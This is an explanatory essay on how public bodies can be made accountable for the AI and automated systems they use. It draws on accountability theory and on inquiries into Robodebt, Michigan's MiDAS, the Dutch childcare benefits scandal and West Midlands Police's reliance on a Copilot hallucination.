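# How government could be made answerable for the AI systems it uses

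## What it means for an institution to answer for an AI system

A public body that uses artificial intelligence (AI) has a continuing duty to explain what its systems do, correct their errors and remedy any harm they cause, regardless of who holds its posts. Ministries, councils, police forces and benefits offices use software to rank cases, flag irregular claims, draft letters and sometimes make decisions. Typically, one person proposes a system, another buys it, a supplier builds it, a senior official approves it, and front-line staff act on its output. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dispute over whether accountability should fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. Some scholars doubt that existing procedures can still identify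 a responsible actor.

Companies have the same problem, but a person who depends on a state benefit cannot go to another provider, as a shopper who distrusts one retailer's software can. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) concludes from this that AI used with the authority of the state needs a higher level of accountability, including ways for people to challenge decisions that affect them.

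### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, a benefits agency handles 500,000 claims a year. It has bought a model, which is software that has learned from past cases to give each new claim a score. The model flags 10,000 claims for review, of which 2,000 turn out to be overpaid and 8,000 do not.

In these invented figures, the model flags one claim in fifty, and four in five of the flagged claims were not overpaid. How much harm this does depends on what the agency does after a flag. If a caseworker spends ten minutes reviewing the file while payments continue, most of the 8,000 people wrongly flagged will never notice. If the agency suspends payment until the review ends, 8,000 households go without income because of a score. Managers decide which of these happens, perhaps in an operating instruction that nobody connects with the purchase of the model. The figures also leave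 out how many of the 490,000 unflagged claims were overpaid, and without that number nobody can tell whether the model does better than picking claims at random.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be one official or a whole agency, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can be a person or a body, such as a minister, a court, an audit office, a parliament or an affected person. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of good government in which people often use the word, and it makes it possible to check whether a given official or agency is accountable at all.

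The duty to explain covers performance, outcomes and procedures, and after a failure it usually covers reasons as well. Bovens does not count propaganda or general public information as an account, because an account goes to a particular forum and the actor must give it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that answering for a computer system requires records of how people built it and how it operated. If nobody at the invented agency kept the supplier's test results, even an honest director can explain little.

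An agency that publishes its model's error rate is still not accountable for it unless a particular body has the job of reading the figure and questioning the agency about it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability.

After asking questions, those holding the institution to account pass judgement, which may be favourable, and consequences may follow. Scholars have argued over whether accountability requires sanctions. Bovens sides with those who think it does, since the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from handing over information. But he prefers the wider word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries can be very effective at securing redress despite having no formal power to punish. Consequences can also be indirect, as when an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses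 the head of the agency.

Most agencies face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A parliamentary committee may want to know whether the invented agency's model saves money, a judge whether the law allows a suspension based on a score, and the claimant why it happened to her. An answer that satisfies the committee may be useless to the claimant. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites research on the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and barely accountable to the people its decisions affect. When its defenders call it accountable, they mean that it answers to those who delegated its power. Its critics mean the account that anyone owes for harm done, even without a contract. The invented agency could likewise report to its ministry every quarter but have no one who can answer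 a claimant's letter.

Lechterman also points out that accountability procedures check conduct against a standard but cannot supply that standard. An auditor can establish that the invented agency reviewed 8,000 correct claims, but somebody has to decide how much error is tolerable before anyone can judge whether that is too many. Lechterman still thinks formal procedures are worth having while people disagree about standards, because they can expose and discourage gross wrongdoing.

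The purposes of accountability can conflict too. Bovens finds three in the literature: popular control of government, preventing abuses of power, and learning from mistakes. Strict integrity controls may help prevent abuse but also push staff to follow procedure for its own sake, so that they learn less. The same arrangement may therefore look excellent on constitutional grounds but poor to someone who wants fewer errors the following year.

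### Responsibility before the event, after it, and in court

Before any harm occurs, responsibility is a duty to take care. Someone has to test the model, watch its error rate and make sure reviewers have enough time to disagree with it. Afterward, responsibility means blaming the people at fault and making amends to the people hurt.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), sets out the usual conditions for blaming a person: their act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. A director who did not foresee a caseworker's particular mistake can still be blamed if the director should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

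Repair needs none of this. If the invented agency wrongly stops a payment it should restore the money, whether or not anyone was careless.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Lechterman reports one view that responsibility is a prerequisite, and another, from Helen Nissenbaum's work on computing, that people can owe an account of what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Nissenbaum's view suits institutions better. A director who arrived last month deserves no blame for the earlier choice of model, but should still have to account for it. Otherwise, a parliamentary committee would have nobody to question once the people who chose the model had left.

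That view has a drawback. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, defines responsibility as contributing to an outcome and accountability as having to answer for it or suffer sanctions. He wants the two to stay close together, because penalizing people who could not reasonably think themselves responsible is less likely to encourage care. The sensible reading is that the new director inherits the duty to explain and correct the fault, but not the punishment for it. If the director then learns of the fault and leaves it alone, it is fair to blame them for what follows.

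Legal liability is separate, and exists where a particular law allows a court to order payment, impose a penalty or require some other remedy. Its reach differs between countries for reasons that have little to do with fault. Bovens reported in 2007 that most Western countries accepted the liability of organisations in civil, administrative and even criminal law, but that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from prosecution. Only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government. An agency can also owe an explanation when it has broken no law. For example, the 8,000 fruitless reviews in the invented example might all be lawful.

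### The problem of many hands

Answering for an AI system is hard in practice because of the problem of many hands, which Thompson described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many different ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

Suppose the invented agency suspended payments, and hardship followed. The analyst who proposed the purchase had asked only for a list of doubtful claims. The supplier had tested the model on another region's data and said so in an annex. The manager who set the score at which a claim goes to review did not know that payment would stop. The caseworkers followed their instructions. Each of them can give a truthful account in which someone else's step was decisive.

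Thompson finds two quick remedies inadequate. A leader can "take responsibility", but in political organisations this ritual usually does the leader little harm, and it often cuts short the search for whoever made the mistakes. Outsiders can instead blame only the organisation, but this makes every member equally guilty or excuses them all, and individual officials must still carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts fining or condemning organisations, but not as a substitute for holding individuals responsible.

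He also thinks that investigators can trace individual responsibility much further than they usually try to. One common excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that cleared one official, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. Investigators can also get further by being precise about the outcome. They may be unable to say who caused the hardship at the invented agency but still be able to say who decided not to compare the model's flags with the results of the reviews. Thompson accepts that the method has limits, because the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults even after investigators have apportioned them all.

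The problem gets worse over time. Bovens observes that newcomers to a department conform to the practices they find, or think they find, add ideas of their own, and often leave before anyone can see that those ideas worked badly. Organisations come to run on what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Withdrawing a system can also leave responsibilities unresolved, which *AI Debris* (2026) calls "accountability debris". This happens when organisations avoid assigning blame because they fear legal risk or damage to their reputation, and so fail to learn what went wrong.

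Bovens notes that courts and administrative forums often treat the organisation itself as the actor, because they can then address the collective outcome without first working out which official did what. The main reason for placing the duty to answer on the institution is that the agency is still there after the analyst and the manager have left. But an agency can answer only through its staff and records, so it cannot fulfil that duty unless someone in post has the knowledge and authority to do so.

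### Models, systems, use cases and decisions

Arguments about "the AI" often go wrong because the parties mean different things by it. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, gives workable definitions of "model" and "system" in its memorandum M-25-21 (2025). A model is the component that produces outputs from inputs using computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. A system is the data system, software, application or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. At the invented agency, the model computes the score, and the system also includes the database that supplies its data and the screen where a caseworker sees the flag.

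A use case is one AI system put to one purpose in one setting. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines it as the specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission. Most government rules apply at this level because, as Australia's Digital Transformation Agency explains in its policy on government AI, one system can have several applications that differ in purpose and risk. In the policy's example, an agency may treat Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, as a single complex use case and take the precautions that its riskiest application calls for, or it may treat each use separately, with a separate owner. Choosing files for a desk check and triggering suspensions would be two use cases for the invented agency's model. Their stakes are very different, so approval of one should not count as approval of the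 other.

The level below the use case is the single decision, such as suspending one person's payment on one day. Most appeals concern decisions at this level. A claimant who appeals wants reasons that apply to her own file, and telling her that one flag in five proves right (a hypothetical rate) doesn't provide them.

A system can pass at one level and fail at another. Kroll gives the example of a credit score, which may predict default accurately even if loan officers misuse it or lending as a whole discriminates against a disadvantaged group. Engineers tend to look at the instrument, and lawyers and politicians at the outcome, so each side may believe it has answered the other when it has not.

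The US rules also single out "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, a person's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits or for detecting fraud. If a flag suspends payment before any caseworker has opened the file, an American counterpart of the invented agency would have a weak case for saying that its caseworkers make the decisions and use the model only for suggestions.

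### Systems that run on written rules

Much government automation involves no learning, only software applying rules that programmers wrote. OMB does not count systems as AI if their behaviour follows only from human-defined rules. Similarly, under *Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act, the notion of an AI system should not cover systems based on rules that people alone have defined. The AI statement of DAFF, Australia's agriculture department, also excludes rules-based automation, because such systems do not infer how to generate their outputs. By contrast, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from deterministic rules to advanced AI, provided that the system replaces or assists judgement in an administrative decision.

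The choice matters because the AI Act's obligations will reach only a very small part of the automated systems that public authorities use, according to *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*. Yet Rystrøm and colleagues note that hand-written rules also diffuse accountability, and that thousands of intersecting rules can be impossible for anyone to follow. They add that rules can discriminate. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

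Learned models make answers harder to obtain. When engineers write a rule, someone can inspect it before it takes effect, but Kroll argues that a rule a model has extracted from data escapes even that basic scrutiny. For this reason, Rystrøm and colleagues want researchers to stop treating all government AI as one thing. But if the invented agency replaced its model with a hand-written rule that produced the same 8,000 fruitless reviews, the people under review would have the same complaint and the same claim to a reply. The Canadian scope is therefore the better starting point for institutional responsibility, because it depends on the decision, whatever technique is used.

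### What an agency can choose in advance

This confusion is avoidable. Kroll, writing about a rocket failure for which no individual answered, observes that a different governance structure could have made leaders explicitly responsible beforehand. Thompson likewise shifts the focus from blame for past outcomes to responsibility for how an organisation is built, with named people to oversee it. An agency can decide who holds which role, what staff must write down, who has the power to halt a system, and which outsiders may inspect it or hear appeals.

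Existing guidance already treats some of these as choices. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) invites agencies to record who decided to use a system, who acts on its outputs, who monitors it and who can stop it if harm is imminent. It advises spreading these tasks over several officers where feasible. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* lets agencies split ownership of a use case between business and technology staff and change it over the system's life. This freedom is useful because agencies differ, but an agency that divides ownership without saying who answers for what creates the problem of many hands.

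A test for any such design begins with a departure. Suppose that everyone who chose the system has left. Could the agency still say:

- what the system does;
- who can stop it;
- why the agency approved it;
- how a wronged person gets redress?

At the invented agency, a good answer about what the system does would cover both how the model computes a score and what happens to a claimant after a flag. The power to stop the system should belong to a post that is currently filled, and the person in that post should know they have it. The reasons given for approval should be the ones officials had at the time, including the errors they expected and accepted, because a forum can learn little about the original decision from a justification written after a scandal. Redress requires a route that any of the invented 8,000 could follow without knowing that a model was involved.

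An agency could answer all four questions promptly and still run a bad system, because the test measures only whether the agency can give an account. Judging that account is up to the forum. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. An agency that cannot say why it approved a system cannot judge whether those reasons still hold, and if nobody knows who can stop the system, it will probably keep running while the agency finds out.

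## How responsibility was lost in four public bodies

Courts, auditors and official inquiries have examined four cases in which a public body could not properly account for an automated system. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment fraud system applied written rules. The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. West Midlands Police, in England, passed on false information from Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI tool. None of these bodies would have passed the four-question test for an agency whose original staff have left.

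### What the systems did

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, devised it, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. But benefits legally depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

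Suppose a hypothetical student claims benefits for half a year while earning nothing, then works for the other half and earns A$26,000. Averaging spreads that income over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The software was designed to work this way, so anyone with seasonal or irregular work could owe nothing and still receive a demand for repayment.

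Between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. Not everyone paid, and The New Daily (2023) put the money wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gave a wider count of more than 500,000 victims.

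Michigan's system made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced a 30-year-old mainframe in October 2013, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). It handled employers' taxes and unemployment benefits. Until August 2015, it could also find a claimant guilty of fraud and assess penalties without a human decision. In some cases, an employer had reported a claimant's wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimant had not earned them during the weeks of the claim.

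The fraud cases from that period involved 49,910 people. One was Grant Bauserman, whose case the Michigan Supreme Court described in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money.

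The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it if parents turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. For a time, one of its risk indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, which the country's data protection authority judged discriminatory in 2020. Much of the harm came after this selection, when officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error or an unpaid contribution, leaving some families owing tens of thousands of euros. Other families came under suspicion through separate investigations of childcare agencies. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

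In the West Midlands case, Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, and the police had to advise the city council's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that gives safety advice on events at sports grounds. Their written report for the group cited a Maccabi match against West Ham United that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, later explained the error in a letter to MPs. On 5 September, Guildford (2026) wrote, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactical planning. The result went into that officer's plan, then into a briefing for senior officers on 17 September and, seven weeks after the search, into the report.

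How far AI contributed to the ban on away fans is uncertain. The advisory group decided on 16 October to recommend no tickets for them. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief inspector of constabulary's letter on the case, found that the police briefing that day did not include the inaccuracies of the later report, so the invented match cannot explain the original ban. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning that officers gave too much weight to whatever fitted their existing view of the fans. But *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs, drew on confidential evidence that Copilot was also the source of some key claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam. The committee understood that some of this material had reached the group's chair in a letter of 10 October, before the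 decision, so other AI output may have contributed to the ban.

All of one club's supporters lost the chance to attend the match in Birmingham, and policing it without them still cost an estimated £2 million, though no money was wrongly taken from anyone.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

In 2014, before the Australian scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew of this advice, according to Information Age. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its finding that he had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. Cabinet ministers, who were best placed to stop the scheme, approved it based on a submission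 that left out the legal problem.

There were later chances to stop the scheme. By the end of 2016 it was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. NACC (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, but it continued for another year.

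The Dutch benefits office was also warned in writing. Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, concluded in 2017 that the office had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. The same year, the National Ombudsman published a report that criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but most of them waited years for it.

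The appeals figures alone gave the Michigan agency reason to suspect a fault. A state audit in February 2016 found that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 and that judges had sided with the agency in only 21 percent of non-fraud cases (FOX 17, 2016). That percentage does not measure the accuracy of the fraud findings, but an agency that loses most of its ordinary appeals has good reason to check its harsher decisions too.

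Appeals also revealed only a small part of the problem. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency (2017), in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, reported that 4,955 of the fraud cases had gone through appeals, while 62,784 had led to a penalty without an appeal. When staff reviewed the unappealed cases, they reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings. A manager who took the lack of an appeal as agreement would have been wrong about most of the people who did not appeal. The invented benefits agency could make the same error if it judged its model by how few of the 8,000 wrongly flagged claimants complained.

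In most of the Michigan reversals, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They might still owe a repayment, even though they were not guilty of fraud.

At West Midlands Police, the person answering for the force was not among those who knew about Copilot. When MPs asked in December 2025 where the West Ham match had come from, Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. The Home Affairs Committee understood that others in the force had by then disclosed the use of AI. Guildford said he learned of it on 9 January. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally but criticised a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he had had five weeks to find out.

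Any of several officers could have checked a list of past fixtures and caught the invented match before it reached the advisory group. This is a small example of the problem of many hands. The intelligence manager had supplied a search result, the silver commander had a plan to write, and senior officers approved a report they could assume somebody had already checked.

### Human review

A common proposal for making automated decisions answerable is to put a person between the software and the decision. Michigan's review gives unusually direct evidence of how much that helps. The computer program alone decided 40,195 of the unappealed cases, and reviewers later reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings. The program started the other 22,589 cases and passed them to investigators, and reviewers still reversed 44 percent of those.

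Some of the difference may have arisen because the program sent investigators the cases in which fraud was more likely, not because of their judgement. Even so, people had looked at these files and accused claimants of fraud in almost 10,000 cases that the agency later reversed.

In the Netherlands, reviewers were in an even weaker position. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who received a high-scoring application got no information about why it had scored highly. They could check the parents' papers for mistakes, but could not tell whether the original suspicion was reasonable.

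West Midlands Police had specialists for this work but bypassed them. Cooke found that some of the material in the report of 24 October had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force also had independent advisers on data. The West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee's *'A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation': Response to Consultation* (2023) describes specialist work going back to 2019. But advisers can only examine tools they are told about, and the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

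### Missing and ignored records

On 1 October, West Midlands officers spoke by video to Dutch commanders about the disorder in Amsterdam, and that conversation helped turn the force against admitting away fans. Nobody recorded the call. The officer who took notes by hand turned them into an email eight days later and disposed of the originals. When the Dutch police disputed what the force attributed to them, Cooke's inquiry could not establish exactly what they had said. It also found that officers had written up other important matters long after the event.

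The later report to the advisory group gave a false impression of solid evidence. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in what the police supplied. For example, the report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal.

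The Australian and Dutch failures differed because the crucial documents existed. A department had legal advice on Robodebt in its files, but the scheme went to Cabinet without it. Palmen's memo did not reach the Dutch parliament until 2020, and parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. Good record-keeping would not have helped much in either country unless outsiders could get the records.

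In Michigan, the people accused often lacked the information they needed to reply. Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, faced more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and told the agency that its earlier messages had never reached him. A second state audit, reported by FOX 17 (2016) that April, found that the agency had to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. But the agency had kept enough records to reopen tens of thousands of old cases and separate those decided by software from those an investigator had seen, which was needed to calculate the two reversal rates.

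### Who forced an answer

The bodies closest to each agency mostly failed to hold it to account. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging and oversight agencies held several inquiries, but the Robodebt scheme carried on. A tribunal's ruling settled one person's debt and did not bind the department in the next case, so the department could keep sending the same notices however often it lost.

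Litigation ended the practice by putting the legality of the method itself in question. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme that month. A full public explanation took longer and depended on politics. Labor promised a royal commission before it won the 2022 election, and the commission then heard 115 witnesses.

In the Netherlands, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament kept raising the matter. The country's highest administrative court had for years upheld the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits, and changed its position only in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that parliament and the courts were among those at fault.

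Michigan claimants sued in federal court, and a 2017 settlement wrote the agency's reforms into a binding agreement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*). The agency had already stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, so the settlement's main value was to make it harder to start them again.

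In 2022 the claim for damages led the Michigan Supreme Court to hold, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. The state can be liable for what its agents do even if they were not following an official policy, so claimants do not have to show that a wrong was the state's settled practice. This removes much of the difficulty they face when many hands contributed to the wrong. The dissenting justices mainly objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages, and did not defend MiDAS.

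The police case moved fastest, largely because a newspaper checked the force's claims with the Dutch police and published their denials in November 2025. Two bodies closer to the force had already had a chance to challenge it. The advisory group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the group then accepted the answer it was given. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, seemed to MPs to put defending him first. It was the inspectorate, which had access to about 200 documents and 20 interviews, that heard from someone in the force that the match was "an AI hallucination".

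### What happened to officials, agencies and victims

The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed part of its report in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, and began only in April 2025. The public did not learn who the six were until its findings came out in 2026. They were five public servants and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who was social services minister when the scheme began, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

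The commission found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and none by the other four. ACOSS (2026), the national body for Australia's welfare sector, named Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former departmental secretary, among those cleared and said that the findings would be devastating to victims. The commission looked at particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and asked whether anyone's conduct in them was corrupt. An official can run a department badly, or fail to ask whether a scheme is legal, without being corrupt in that sense.

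Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result. The NACC concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial. It also made no new recommendations because, it said, the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's relevant reforms. The victims reached a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, much of it refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

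The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. Parents whom the state recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. In December 2024 Palmen, whose 2017 memo had not been acted on, became the junior minister responsible for redress.

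Michigan's governor brought in new leaders for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. One of them, Michelle Beebe, said in 2017 that she meant to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit". That attitude may well have helped the agency reopen its old cases frankly, but it also left the public without an account of who had approved automatic findings of fraud. The agency promised to refund more than $20.8 million. In December 2023 it was still waiting to replace the computer system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023).

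The separate settlement of the Bauserman case shows how a right to damages can reach only some of the people harmed. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency had first estimated that about 40,000 people were affected. Claimants had only six months to act after the state first took their money, so a 2019 ruling excluded everyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. The number who filed is 8 percent of the agency's original estimate. Some of the rest may have received refunds through the agency's own review, and some never lost money. Michigan Public (2023) quoted the court's order, which said that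 only some of those accused were "forced to pay, or had their tax refunds intercepted" without a chance to be heard.

The chief constable of West Midlands Police faced consequences within days. On 14 January 2026 the Home Secretary told the House of Commons that she had no confidence in him but left any further action to the statutory process, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). He retired that month and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). His temporary successor suspended Copilot and promised training across the force, The Jewish Chronicle reported.

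In August 2026, after Guildford had retired, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, announced that it was investigating him, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. IOPC (2026) stressed that the investigation does not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow. It also said the briefing of 24 October underpinned the ban, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's finding that the group had made its decision eight days earlier. The investigators will need to establish the order of events before they can say what effect any carelessness had.

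### What a better design would need

These cases are better evidence of where safeguards failed than of which ones would have worked. They cannot show how often any design works, because they are known for having failed. Other agencies may have ignored similar warnings about systems that turned out to be sound, or kept equally poor notes without harming anyone. Investigators also read old warnings knowing what followed, so the warnings look clearer to them than they did to a busy official at the time.

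All four cases support a rule that legal objections, lost appeals and the discovery of a false statement should go to a named official who has the power to stop the system and must reply in writing. A copy should go to someone outside the programme, because in Australia an official with a role in the scheme misled the people meant to scrutinise it.

All four cases also support giving some outside body access to original documents and the power to examine a system as a whole. In Australia and Michigan, appeals corrected individual decisions but could not make either agency reconsider the method that produced those decisions.

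The three benefits cases also show that once an agency finds a fault, it should look for everyone affected without waiting for complaints. Michigan's figures on people who never appealed are the best evidence for this. The Dutch and West Midlands cases are the strongest argument for keeping records from the time of the decision and handing them over intact, and the Michigan case shows what an agency can repair when it has them. The Michigan and Dutch evidence also suggests that human review does little good unless reviewers know why a case is in front of them and have a real chance to decide that the software was wrong to flag it.

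Some requirements rest on a single case. Only the Dutch scandal directly supports testing a learned model for its use of nationality, although the reason for such testing hardly depends on how many scandals there have been. Only the West Midlands case supports labelling AI-generated statements so that the next reader knows to check them. Only the Michigan case shows a short legal deadline excluding most victims from a settlement.

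Of the four cases, only Robodebt shows a conflict between finding out what happened and punishing those responsible. An inquiry that can compel officials to testify may learn more, but prosecutors may then be unable to use that testimony. Before setting up such an inquiry, a government should decide which of the two aims matters more and tell the victims what it has decided.

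## Choosing who should answer

In those four cases, people made visible mistakes, such as ignoring legal advice or not checking a fact. It is harder to decide who should answer when nobody made a mistake. Suppose the invented agency's manual tells staff to stop payment on every flagged claim until an officer has reviewed it. A manager sets the model's threshold within the permitted range. The officers review all 10,000 flagged claims and correctly clear the 8,000 that were not overpaid. Everyone has followed procedure, but 8,000 households have gone without money until their reviews were finished because the model flagged their claims.

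Those who might answer for a government's use of an AI system are the officer who makes the final decision, a named senior official, the agency as a body, and whoever designs and oversees how it works.

### The officer who takes the final decision

The officer is the only person in the chain who looks at an individual claim and can refuse to act on the flag. If responsibility belongs to whoever makes the final decision, it belongs to the officer, and many governments have written their rules on that assumption. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight, meaning a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require that staff keep their discretion, and seven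 call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand it and weigh other evidence.

Green objects that most research finds people bad at this job. Reviewers tend to defer to automated advice, which is known as automation bias, and training reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States make the opposite mistake, often overruling software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which puts more people in jail. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the software's output does not reliably help, and in some experiments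 it made people trust wrong advice more.

But Green also cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) write that many users, including some officials, trust AI output indiscriminately. Yet one of the studies they cite, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment was with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them wary.

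Officers at the hypothetical agency would have an advantage over judges because their decisions would be easier to check. Payroll records can usually settle whether a claim was overpaid, but nobody can check whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Even so, Michigan's investigators made thousands of fraud findings that the state agency later reversed, so checkable facts alone do not prevent wrong findings.

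Officers also need time to check the flags. Suppose the invented agency has five review officers who each work 1,600 hours a year. That gives them 8,000 hours in total, or 48 minutes for each of the 10,000 flags. In that time an officer has to read the file, compare it with payroll records, perhaps telephone an employer, make a decision and write down the reasons. Some claims will take ten minutes and others most of a day. If hurried officers wrongly upheld the flags on one in ten of the 8,000 sound claims, 800 people would get false demands for money, each with an officer's name on it.

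The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the people who built or bought the system. Schmitz and Bryson describe such a person as someone who can be punished but has no real room to decide.

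Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the detective had not chosen to use the system.

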